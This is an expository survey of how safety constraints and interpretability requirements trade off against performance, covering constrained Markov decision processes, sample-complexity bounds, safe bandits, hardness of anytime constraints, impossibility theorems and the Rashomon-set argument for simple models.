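# Performance, safety and explanation in constrained decision-making: what can and cannot be had together

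## What it means for performance, safety and explanation to conflict

Automated systems now make or influence decisions about credit, medical treatment, traffic and the answers people get to their questions. The people who build and regulate these systems usually want good results by some measure, some assurance against harm, and an account of how the system decides. Researchers in control theory, machine learning, statistics and mathematical logic have studied whether one system can provide all three. Some of their results are proofs that no system can meet a certain set of requirements. Others measure how much of one requirement a system must give up to meet another. Quite a few supposed conflicts disappear once someone states the requirements exactly.

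### Policies, constraints and prices

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each situation an action or, if the policy is randomised, a probability for each action. A designer starts from a *policy class*, the set of policies she is willing to consider, such as every neural network of a certain size or every decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) with at most eight leaves. Performance is a number attached to each policy, and she wants it as high as possible. Requirements of safety or explanation rule out some policies, and those that remain form the *feasible set*. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formulates her problem as finding the policy with the highest expected reward in that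 set. The paper uses constrained Markov decision processes, the standard model of repeated decisions with a reward to maximise and costs to keep within a budget, but the same set-up also works for requirements unrelated to safety.

Suppose a system chooses between two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, where cost stands for some harm. The safe action has zero reward and zero cost. A policy is the probability p of taking the risky action, so the expected reward and the expected cost both equal p. Without a limit on cost, the best policy always takes the risky action and earns 1. If the expected cost may not exceed 0.3, the best policy takes the risky action 30% of the time and earns 0.3 on average. The *price* of a constraint is the best performance without it minus the best performance with it, which is 0.7 in this example.

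The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes at which no goal can improve unless another gets worse. In this example, every value of p from 0 to 1 gives an outcome on the frontier, because payment and harm rise one for one. The budget of 0.3 determines which point to use, but somebody has to choose the budget, since it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A third action with payment 0.2 and harm 0.5 would lie off the frontier. Mixing the original two actions half and half gives a payment of 0.5 for the same harm, so the designer would lose nothing by forbidding the third.

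In general, a constraint can never raise the best achievable performance, because any policy that satisfies it was already available without it. Fazelpour (2024) states this for predictive models in *Disciplining Deliberation*, noting that the lowest error within a subset of models can at best equal the lowest error in the full set. But a constraint need not lower the best achievable performance either. Many quite different models often come within a small margin of the best one (the literature calls them the Rashomon set), and if any of them satisfies the constraint, the loss in performance is no larger than that margin. Fazelpour therefore calls it a mistake to assume in advance that requiring fairness or interpretability must reduce accuracy. In the two-action example, the loss is zero if the budget is 1 or more, or if the safe action also yields 1.

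The argument concerns the best policy that exists, which a learning system may never find. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that once a learner knows which states and actions are unsafe, it has less to search and needs fewer samples and less computation. With a fixed number of trials, a constrained learner could well find a better policy than an unconstrained one.

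The argument that fewer options never help also assumes that nobody else responds strategically to the options a decision-maker has. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small game between a defender and an attacker. The defender may guess which of two equally likely states holds, or decline to guess, and a wrong guess is disastrous. Without help, she declines, the attacker chooses his move accordingly, and she gets a payoff of 3. With a perfectly informed and well-meaning AI adviser, she would guess correctly, but the attacker knows this and switches to his other move, which leaves her with 2. A binding rule that kept the adviser silent would therefore raise her payoff.

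### What counts as safe

The limit of 0.3 applied to the average cost. A designer could instead require that harm be avoided with high probability, or that it never occur. In a single choice between the two actions, the most the system can earn on average is 0.3 if the expected cost must be at most 0.3, 0.05 if there must be a 95% chance of no harm, and nothing if harm is banned outright. The ban therefore gives up the full 1 that the system could earn without a limit. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) also describes a weaker level, at which the design only encourages the system to respect the limit.

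Over repeated decisions, the readings differ in a less obvious way. Castellano and colleagues use an example close to the one above. Going left earns 1, does one unit of damage and leads back to the same choice, while going right ends the episode. Suppose total damage may not exceed 5 on average. A policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time satisfies this limit and earns 5 on average, but the damage varies widely between episodes. One episode in six ends with no damage, and about one in three exceeds 5. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. It also earns 5, so the stricter guarantee does not reduce the reward here, provided the policy can track how many times it has gone left. Among policies that depend only on the current situation, the only one that satisfies the strict limit goes right immediately and earns nothing. The reward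 lost to a constraint therefore depends on the policy class as much as on the constraint.

Designers often replace a limit on the probability of danger with a limit on an average, because averages are easier to handle. The expected number of visits to an unsafe state is always at least as large as the probability of any visit, so a policy that keeps the first below 0.05 also keeps the second below 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns humanoid and aerial robots, similarly derives a limit on probability from a limit on cumulative cost, and notes that the two are not equivalent. For example, suppose a policy enters an unsafe state in one run out of a hundred but then stays there for a hundred steps. It meets the 5% limit on probability, but if each step counts as a visit, it averages one visit per run. The limit on expected visits would therefore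 rule it out, along with whatever performance it offered.

The appropriate reading depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system, and warns that they require accurate models and a tolerance for conservative behaviour. Softer constraints suit preferences, or lapses from which the system can recover. In a stochastic environment, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero (*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, 2022), so a ban without exceptions may leave no feasible policy.

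### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

People who ask for an "explainable" system may want either of two things. One is an *interpretable model*, a model or policy simple enough for a person to follow directly. This restricts the policy class, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite and Ben-David, 2020) treats it as a constraint on learning like any other. The other is a *post-hoc explanation*, a separate account of a system that is not itself interpretable, such as a list of the main factors in a loan refusal.

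Many post-hoc techniques work on any model. Fazelpour notes that a rule requiring one of them does not restrict the choice of model, so it creates no trade-off with accuracy. It may still be doubtful whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it agrees with what the system does. A *completely faithful* explanation agrees on every input. Some requirements for post-hoc information do narrow the choice of model in practice. For example, methods for estimating how uncertain a prediction is have a firmer theoretical basis for linear models than for deep networks, so a hospital that needs these estimates may choose a linear model.

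Requiring an explanation to be both short and completely faithful also rules out policies, because some policies have no such explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that in a sufficiently complex environment, no system that performs well has one. The result depends on this complexity, since they note that if the right output is a copy of the input, a perfect system with a perfect short explanation is trivial to produce. The two-action policy also has a short and complete explanation, which is "take the risky action 30% of the time." Their theorem does not settle how much a mostly faithful explanation can achieve.

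### Five kinds of limit

People use the word "impossible" for several situations that call for different responses.

The feasible set may be empty. If the safe action in the example cost 0.4 instead of 0, no mixture of the two actions would bring the expected cost down to 0.3. Mattsson and colleagues prove a less trivial conflict for an AI whose advice a defender and an attacker can both read. No such AI can tell the defender enough to compute her best strategy in every game and also leave the attacker unable to compute his in at least one. The proof assumes that the attacker can compute whatever the defender can, and a little more. If there is at least one game in which the attacker cannot find his best strategy unaided, any two of the three conditions (full help for the defender, some restraint towards the attacker, public advice) are compatible. Mattsson and colleagues use the theorem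 to ask which condition to give up. Vetting users, for instance, means the advice is no longer public.

The best feasible policy may perform worse than the best unconstrained one. The designer can then decide whether the safety is worth a performance loss of 0.7.

Even when a good policy exists, the designer may need more data about the environment to identify it. Castellano and colleagues calculate how many times a learner should try each action in each state to discover, with probability at least 1 − δ, every transition that can occur, including the damaging ones. With S states, A actions and a rarest transition of probability μ, (1/μ) · ln(2S²A/δ) tries suffice. Rare dangers therefore take many tries to discover, even when avoiding them would not reduce performance. For ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 900 tries of each action in each state if the rarest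 transition happens one time in a hundred, and about 90,000 if it happens one time in ten thousand.

Sometimes the designer has all the relevant facts but not enough time to work through them. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender who must divide resources of different strengths between two targets, and whose best strategy depends on whether an exactly even division exists. Determining this is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Sixty resources can be divided in about 10^18 ways, too many to try one by one.

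Finally, a designer may already have a policy that is safe and performs well, while nobody can establish that it is safe. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) connects such limits with Rice's theorem, which extends Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Because the theorem concerns methods meant to work on all programs, it does not rule out checking a particular policy, and the two-action policy can be checked with one line of arithmetic.

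Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems by the mechanism behind the proof: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. These categories only partly match the ones above. A trade-off can leave the feasible set empty or only limit how well one goal can be met alongside another. Intractability concerns the amount of computation required, and unverifiability falls under deduction. Problems of induction often show up as a need for more data, but in cases of indistinguishability, no amount of data can separate two mechanisms that generate identical observations. It helps designers to know which limit they face, because more computing power is no use when the feasible set is empty.

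### Some system, this system and the typical system

Many of the theorems prove that some system with an awkward property exists, so their conclusions do not always hold for a particular system. The clearest example uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, which can stand in for the length of the object's shortest exact description.

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. There are 2^6000 strings of 6,000 bits but fewer than 2^5001 programs of 5,000 bits or less, and each program produces at most one string, so almost all of these strings have complexity above 5,000. Yet Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains why it may be impossible to prove this of even one of them. Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system of axioms has a threshold above which it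 cannot prove any individual string to be complex. Suppose the threshold for the standard axioms of mathematics were 5,000, Bédard's illustrative figure, and suppose a proof existed that some string had complexity above it. A program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes such a claim, and print the string in question. This program is shorter than 5,000 bits, so it would have produced a string that no program of that length can produce. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts the real threshold at roughly 100,000 bits at most for most natural choices of theory.

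It is easy to prove by counting that some systems have no short exact description, but it may be impossible to prove this about a particular deployed system. Finding a short exact description of that system would disprove the claim, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

A result about nearly all strings may not hold for most of the strings people encounter. Datasets drawn uniformly at random are almost all highly complex, but real-world problems disproportionately generate data of low complexity, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A limit that binds in almost every conceivable environment could therefore be slack in the ones where people use these systems, and we can only find out by examining those environments.

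Claims about computing time call for the same caution. A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums; the two-action problem is a tiny example. Linear programs are usually solved with the simplex method. Mathematicians have known since 1972 that versions of this method take exponentially many steps on some inputs, but *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice the number of steps grows about linearly. A user who went by worst-case guarantees would choose the ellipsoid method instead, which *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) describes as uncompetitive in practice.

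Random inputs are a poor model of ordinary ones too. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero. The leading theoretical account of the simplex method's speed adds random noise to every entry, which leaves none at zero. Bach and colleagues instead took their assumptions from textbooks, source code and manuals for real solvers, and proved that a version of the simplex method runs in polynomial time under those assumptions.

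Worst-case theorems still matter for safety. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary, which is a reasonable standard for a system open to hostile users. If one input in a million makes such a system fail, people will look for that input, so the system's average record on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how often it will do harm.

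## How much performance a safety constraint costs

A designer who knows the risks in an environment can calculate exactly how much performance she loses by limiting average cost. If she has to learn the risks from experience, the constraint may also require her to collect more data. How much more depends on whether she can tolerate small violations and whether the limit applies during learning. Some constraints are computationally hard to handle even when she knows every risk.

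### When the risks are known

In a constrained Markov decision process, the system moves between a finite number of states. In each state the policy picks an action, which brings a reward and a cost and affects which state comes next. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses a version in which an episode lasts H steps and each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. The designer wants to maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget b.

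Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. The slow route earns no reward and causes no harm, the middle route earns a reward of 0.6 and causes 0.2 units of harm, and the fast route earns 1 and causes 1 unit of harm. If average harm must not exceed 0.3, the best policy takes the middle route seven times out of eight and the fast route otherwise, which reaches the limit and earns 0.65 on average. The robot would earn 1 without the constraint, so the constraint reduces its average reward by 0.35. The best policy that doesn't randomise always takes the middle route and earns 0.6.

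With more states and steps, there are far too many policies to compare one by one. Ten states, two actions and ten steps already allow about 10^30 policies, even without randomising. Designers instead work with a policy's *occupancy measure*, which lists how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state at each step, and has only 200 entries in this case. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these entries. The requirement that the system arrive in a state as often as it acts there is also an equation between weighted sums. The problem is therefore a linear program, and Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) write it in this form in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. In the resulting policy, the probability of an action in a state at a given step is that action's share of the state's total at that step.

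Instead of setting a budget, the designer could subtract a penalty of 0.5 from the robot's reward for each unit of cost. After the penalty, the middle and fast routes are both worth 0.5 and the slow route is worth 0. Any mixture of the middle and fast routes is then optimal, including the one with a cost of exactly 0.3. This penalty is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint. It equals the extra reward per extra unit of risk budget, so raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the best reward from 0.65 to 0.70. Developers who train language models often penalize drift from the original model in the same way.

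The multiplier is 3 for budgets below 0.2, because more budget lets the robot swap the slow route for the middle one, which earns a reward of 0.6 and uses 0.2 of the budget. The multiplier is 0.5 between 0.2 and 1, and zero above 1. In a constrained Markov decision process, the multiplier never rises as the budget grows, because mixing the best policies for two budgets gives the average of their rewards and uses no more than the average of the budgets. The first bit of permitted risk therefore adds at least as much reward as any later bit of the same size, and a designer who moves from a total ban to a small budget may recover much of the lost performance.

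In these problems, the right charges always lead to the same best reward as the budgets. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) rely on an earlier proof of this property, known as having no "duality gap", in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. Their algorithm, like those of Vaswani and Liu and their colleagues, repeatedly solves an ordinary problem without constraints, raising the charge if the resulting policy goes over budget and lowering it if there is budget left over. The final policy is a mixture of all the policies along the way. For the robot, the algorithm would switch back and forth between the middle and fast routes, and the mixture would approach the seven-to-one split.

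If a policy with the highest reward already stays within the budget, the constraint does not lower the highest achievable reward. The multiplier is then zero, and the designer can ignore the constraint when computing that reward.

The multiplier's largest possible value depends on the *safety slack* ζ (zeta), the budget minus the expected cost of the safest policy. The robot's slack is 0.3 because the slow route has zero cost. Liu and colleagues prove that tightening the budget by an amount Δ lowers the best reward by at most ΔH/ζ per episode. This is because replacing the best policy with the safest one a fraction Δ/ζ of the time meets the tighter budget and loses at most that fraction of H, the maximum reward. With ten steps per episode, tightening the budget by 0.01 lowers the best reward by at most 0.1 if the slack is 1, but could lower it by up to 1, a tenth of the maximum, if the slack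 is 0.1.

### Learning the risks from data

Usually the designer doesn't know how the environment responds to each action and has to estimate this from data. Her estimates will contain errors, so she has to decide whether the final policy may slightly exceed the budget. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy must come within ε of the best reward and may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it must come equally close to the best reward without exceeding the budget at all. Both guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty, because the data may be unrepresentative by chance.

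Liu and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility, which permits small constraint violations, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) are enough for strict feasibility, which permits none. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted error and ζ the slack. The relaxed figure matches the known minimum for learning without constraints, so a designer who accepts small violations needs hardly any extra data in the worst case.

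The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the horizon and ζ is the slack. For a horizon of 10, this factor is 100 if the slack is 1 and 10,000 if the slack is 0.1. With ten states, two actions and a permitted error of 0.5, the relaxed formula gives 80,000 episodes, while the strict one gives 8 million and 800 million. These figures omit constants, so they aren't forecasts, but they show how quickly the requirement grows. The factor depends on the slack per step, ζ/H, which is how much room the safest policy leaves at each step.

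The factor comes from the safety margin. To be sure of staying within the real budget, the learner aims for a slightly smaller one, with a margin that covers the errors in its cost estimates. But tightening the budget by Δ can reduce reward by ΔH/ζ, so to keep the total loss below ε, the margin can be at most about εζ/H. The learner therefore has to estimate costs H/ζ times more precisely than under relaxed feasibility. The data needed grows with the square of the precision, which gives the factor H²/ζ².

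Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this in general. They explain the idea with a choice between two actions. Suppose one action earns 10 but exceeds the budget by 0.1, while the other earns nothing and stays 0.1 below it. The best policy takes each action half the time and earns 5. If the learner underestimates the second action's margin as 0.09, it has to take that action about 52.6% of the time to stay within the budget on its own figures, and it earns about 4.74. An error of 0.01 in the margin therefore reduces the reward by about 0.26. If both margins were 1 instead of 0.1, the same error would reduce it by only about 0.025. Overestimating the margin would lead the learner to exceed the budget, so it can't simply assume the best case.

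The full proof places such a difference in a larger environment, where S × A combinations of state and action look almost the same and one may be slightly better than the rest. A learner that only maximizes reward could ignore the difference, because it is much smaller than ε. But the better action also does slightly more to meet the constraint, so the policy can spend less time on safe actions that give no reward, and this increases the total reward by an amount comparable to ε. The learner therefore has to test every combination closely enough to find the better one, if it exists. Vaswani and colleagues prove the bound for learners with a simulator that can try any action in any state. Liu and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to learners that have to run whole episodes, because a simulator can be used to run those episodes.

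Having several constraints may require even more data. With d constraints, the upper bounds of Buckley and colleagues grow in proportion to d under relaxed feasibility and to d³ under strict feasibility, so ten constraints multiply the bounds by 10 in the relaxed case and 1,000 in the strict case. Buckley and colleagues don't prove that every algorithm needs this much data. Vaswani and colleagues note that estimating several unknown constraints should add only a logarithmic factor in the relaxed case, so at least part of the growth may come from the method of proof.

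### Staying safe while learning

A safety guarantee for the final policy may not hold while the system is learning. Liu and colleagues' algorithm deliberately underestimates how much of the budget rarely tried actions will use, so that it will try them, and some learning episodes may exceed the budget as a result. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all these episodes. It meets the budget on average, but some of the policies in it may not. This is acceptable if the system learns in a simulator and the budget limits average fuel use, but much less so if it learns on patients.

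No learner can be safe from the first action onward unless it already knows something about which actions are safe. Suppose one of two buttons does damage and the learner has no idea which. If it presses the left button with probability q, the probability of damage is q if the left button is the dangerous one and 1 − q if the right one is. Whatever q is, at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. The learner can't reduce this risk by collecting data first, because it can only collect data by pressing a button.

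Algorithms that are safe throughout learning therefore start from a policy already known to be safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known policy that stays strictly inside every limit, such as a cautious rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits. If the learner also knows how far inside the limits this policy stays, then with high probability every policy it runs is safe, and after T episodes it falls short of the best safe performance by an amount of order 1/√T. If it doesn't know this margin, it can use a cautious estimate. If it doesn't know a safe policy, it has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a total violation that stays below a constant however long learning lasts. That might be acceptable when violations cause wear on a machine, but not when a single violation could kill someone.

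The performance lost to this caution is easiest to see in a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice between actions in which the situation never changes. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a version in which each action is a list of numbers, such as the doses of several drugs. An action's result and its harm are both weighted sums of these numbers, with unknown weights. Every action must be safe with high probability, and the learner starts with a known upper limit on the size of the weights. For example, if a doctor knows that a drug does at most 5 units of harm per unit of dose, and the limit on harm is 1, then she knows that any dose up to 0.2 is safe. If the drug actually does 2 units of harm per unit of dose, doses up to 0.5 are also safe, but she has to learn this from smaller doses.

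Amani and colleagues' algorithm first tries random actions from the set it knows to be safe. It then chooses the most promising action among those that would be safe under every plausible value of the weights. Its *regret* is the total performance it loses over T rounds compared with always taking the best safe action. If the best safe action lies exactly on the safety boundary, their upper bound on the regret is of order T^(2/3). If there is a gap between this action and the boundary, and the learner knows the size of the gap, the bound is of order √T, as in the same problem without a safety constraint. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10,000 in the boundary case and 1,000 with a known gap. The corresponding bound on the average loss per round falls to 0.01 after a million rounds in the boundary case and after 10,000 rounds with a known gap.

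The exponent of two thirds comes from a trade-off between exploration and caution. After n rounds of exploration, the learner's uncertainty about the boundary is of order 1/√n, so it has to stay about that far inside the boundary in every later round. The total loss is roughly n from exploration plus T/√n from caution, which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). When there is a gap, the learner can stop exploring once its uncertainty is smaller than the gap, because the best action is then among those it knows to be safe. For a fixed gap, the required exploration grows only logarithmically with T. A learner that doesn't know the gap has only the T^(2/3) guarantee, although Amani and colleagues found in simulations that estimating the gap during learning avoids much of the extra loss.

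Amani and colleagues didn't prove a matching lower bound for the boundary case, and left open whether another algorithm could beat T^(2/3). Safety itself may not require so much regret. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, consider learners that also receive noisy measurements of the harm after each action, which Amani's learner does not. They report that cautious methods achieve regret of order √T if they start from a known safe region, and that the regret is larger if this region is small. They also prove a matching lower bound. Every method has some problem on which either its regret or its total violation is at least of order √T, so a method that never violates the constraint must have at least that much regret on some problem.

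Chen and colleagues also show that tolerating small violations can reduce regret. Their algorithm takes any action that could plausibly be safe, and its regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of T, or about 190 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds, again ignoring constants. It works without a known safe region. Its total violation grows with √T, but mostly through very small excesses, and violations above any fixed size add up to only about log²T. They argue that this is often good enough in a drug trial, since a patient whose organ function drops slightly more than the official limit is in practically the same condition as one just within it. They don't let very safe rounds offset unsafe ones, since that would defeat the purpose if each round is a different patient. However, the cautious method would still be the right choice for an overdose with a sharp threshold.

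### Limits that must hold at every moment

Limiting a vehicle's average fuel use isn't enough, because it could still run out on a particular trip. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that require the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every point in every run. A good policy has to keep track of that total, as with the damage limit in the example from Castellano and colleagues. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even with perfect knowledge of the environment.

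McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step, the policy either takes the next item or leaves it. Taking an item earns its value, but its weight counts towards the limit. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the best way to pack the knapsack, which is NP-hard. Randomising doesn't help, because for every randomised policy that stays within the limit, there is a non-random one that also stays within it and does at least as well.

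In a simple example, one item has weight 6 and value 7, and two others each have weight 5 and value 5. If the total weight may never exceed 10, the best choice is the two lighter items, with a total value of 10. If only the average weight must stay within 10, the best policy always takes the heavy item and adds a lighter one 80% of the time. Its average value is 11, but its total weight exceeds 10 in 80% of runs. Lowering the limit to 9.9 reduces the average value only slightly, to 10.9. Under the strict limit, the best value drops to 7 because the two lighter items no longer fit together. Linear programming handles average budgets well, but it doesn't work for strict limits because of these jumps.

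McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Suppose a vehicle refuels on the way to its destination, and at each stop it must take a fixed amount of fuel or none. Its tank holds 20 litres, and it uses fuel only on the last stretch, which takes 20 litres. It can't collect more than the tank holds or less than the last stretch needs, so it must collect exactly 20 litres. If the stops offer 7, 8 and 9 litres, no combination works. If they offer 7, 8 and 12, the last two do. With forty stops there are about a trillion combinations, so a feasible policy may exist that no one can find in a reasonable time. A designer might have trouble distinguishing this from a case where no feasible policy exists.

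### Whether real environments are easier

All these lower bounds and hardness results concern worst cases, and real problems may be easier, as they are for the simplex method. McMahan and Zhu say that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic for their problem. The case for this is strongest for computation. Their exact algorithm adds the running total of costs to the description of the current state and solves an ordinary problem without constraints. How long this takes depends on how many different totals can occur. If the cost of each step is a whole number from 0 to 10, a hundred steps allow at most 1,001 totals, and the problem is easy. The fuel problem above is also easy if all amounts are in whole litres and the tank is of ordinary size. It becomes hard when the numbers are very large or have many decimal places.

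McMahan and Zhu add that their algorithm technically runs in polynomial time on any real machine, because computers store numbers with fixed precision. They concede that this helps little in practice. With random costs between 0 and 1, nearly every combination of choices gives a different total, and the exact algorithm already took about a minute for fifteen steps.

Allowing small violations helps here too. By rounding the totals, McMahan and Zhu obtain policies that earn at least the best reward possible within the budget and exceed the budget by no more than 10%. This took about two seconds for a hundred steps. A designer who can't allow any excess can run the same method with a smaller budget. In theory this could lose a lot of reward. In the knapsack example, cutting the limit from 10 to 9.1 lowers the best value from 10 to 7. But in McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the strict and permissive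 versions earned almost the same reward, even in the worst of ten trials at each length, which suggests that typical cases are much easier than the worst ones. However, the trials used random numbers instead of real problems, and only one constraint. The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so it might still be too slow for a system with a dozen of them.

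Favourable structure in a problem reduces the data a learner needs by less than one might hope. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study systems that run indefinitely, and describe each environment by how long it takes to settle down and how much its starting state matters. Learning takes less data when the environment settles quickly. But strict feasibility still multiplies the requirement by 1/ζ², with the slack now measured per step, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case, even among environments that match on both measures. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues also holds for problems that look easy, in which every alternative to the best action is either clearly worse or clearly unsafe. A learner that knew the constraints would incur only about log²T regret on these problems. Clear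 differences between the actions don't remove the difficulty of locating the constraint boundary precisely.

A small error in a cost changes little if the best policy is comfortably inside the limit or a much safer alternative is available. The two-action example is sensitive to such errors because its best policy uses the entire budget and even its safest action is only just within it. Many real systems may have more room for error, but designers shouldn't assume so, because competition and cost-cutting tend to push systems towards their limits.

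She can estimate the slack before committing herself. Vaswani and colleagues show how to do this to within 20% with a simulator, using about SAH³/ζ² samples, where H is the effective horizon. Strict feasibility requires H²/ε² times as many, or 400 times as many for a horizon of 10 and a permitted error of 0.5. If the slack is small, she can look for a safer fallback policy or ask whether the budget could be slightly larger, because doubling the slack cuts the data required for strict feasibility to a quarter.

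## Whether an interpretable model must be less accurate

Requiring a model to be interpretable, like imposing a safety limit, can't improve the best model available. But it can improve the model a designer ends up with, because she has to find it using limited data. For many tables of noisy records about people, such as loan histories, a model that fits on an index card does about as well as any other. For images and text, the loss of accuracy can be large, and for one way of sorting data into groups, mathematicians have proved how large it can get.

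### Two sources of error

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. Dziugaite and Ben-David start from all the models the hospital might consider and assume that someone can judge each one interpretable or not. The standard for interpretability could be a limit on the size of a decision tree, or a group of people agreeing that the image regions a network relies on look sensible. Their conclusions hold for any standard that gives a yes or no for each model and does not depend on the training data.

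A learned model's error has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the class. *Estimation error* is the additional error that arises when the learner picks a different model because its data is limited. Restricting the class can't reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error, since a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

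Suppose the best model of any kind is wrong for 3% of patients and the best interpretable model for 5%. With 1,000 patient records, estimation error might add 6 points when the hospital chooses from all models and 2 points when it chooses only from interpretable ones. The totals are 9% and 7%, so using only interpretable models makes the hospital's predictions more accurate. If estimation error falls with the square root of the number of records, as standard bounds suggest, 4,000 records would halve it and both totals would be 6%. With 100,000 records the totals would be 3.6% and 5.2%, so the interpretable model's error rate would be 1.6 points higher. If simple models do as well as complex ones in a small study, we therefore can't infer whether they still would with much more data.

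How many records are enough depends on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples for which the class can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. The class of rules that predict a return for everyone above a certain age has dimension 1. It can fit either label for one patient, but for two patients it can't label the younger one yes and the older one no. With dimension d and m records, estimation error is at most of the order √(d/m). Once m is far larger than the dimension of the full class, the restriction can reduce estimation error by almost nothing, so only the gap in approximation error matters.

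Dziugaite and Ben-David note that the larger class can also have the lower estimation error. If it contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink like d/m instead of √(d/m), where d is the dimension of the class and m is the number of records. With 10,000 records and a dimension of 100, that is 1%, ignoring constants. An interpretable class with a dimension of only 10, but no nearly perfect model, would have a bound of about 3.2%, so it could do worse on both approximation and estimation error. Nearly perfect models exist only where the data almost fully determine the outcome, which is one reason noise matters so much in this debate.

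### How simple is simple enough

A designer who wants to know how much accuracy is lost with each simplification needs more than a yes-or-no standard. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, build models in small steps, such as adding one branch to a tree or changing one coefficient in a formula. Plotting the lowest achievable error against the number of steps then gives a Pareto frontier between accuracy and interpretability.

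Their toy example estimates a child's age from height and weight, all on standardised scales. The best formula is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The best formula that uses only height has an error of 0.42, so limiting the formula to one measurement raises the error by 0.17.

The longer formula is also odd to explain, because it subtracts weight even though heavier children tend to be older. Reading the weight term first gives a model with an error of 4.74, which is worse than ignoring both measurements (2.04). Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose scoring a model by its errors at every step, with lower scores being better. If all steps count equally, the most accurate formula, read height first, scores 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38. An alternative that starts with the best height-only formula and then adds weight scores 0.42 + 0.39 = 0.81. A designer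 who wants each stage of the explanation to make sense might therefore accept a final error of 0.39 instead of 0.25. If each step counts ten times as much as the one before, the most accurate formula scores better.

Some of the disagreement about whether simple models are less accurate is about what counts as simple. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was probably thinking of linear models and trees grown by a 1984 algorithm called CART. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending has to change at a constant rate with age, but the real risk falls and then levels off. A *generalised additive model* gives each factor its own curve and adds the results, so it can represent this pattern and still fit on a sheet of paper.

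### The argument from noise

Rudin and her collaborators also have a general argument for why simple models so often do well, set out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Two loan applicants with identical records may have different outcomes, and this noise means that no model can predict everyone correctly. They argue that noise also makes a model's measured performance vary more from sample to sample, which makes it easier to fit accidents of the training data. The designer then notices that her model does badly on fresh data and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction perform nearly as well as the best one.

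That fraction is the *Rashomon ratio*, and the models themselves form the Rashomon set. If the set is large and simple models are spread throughout the space of possible models, the set probably contains some simple models.

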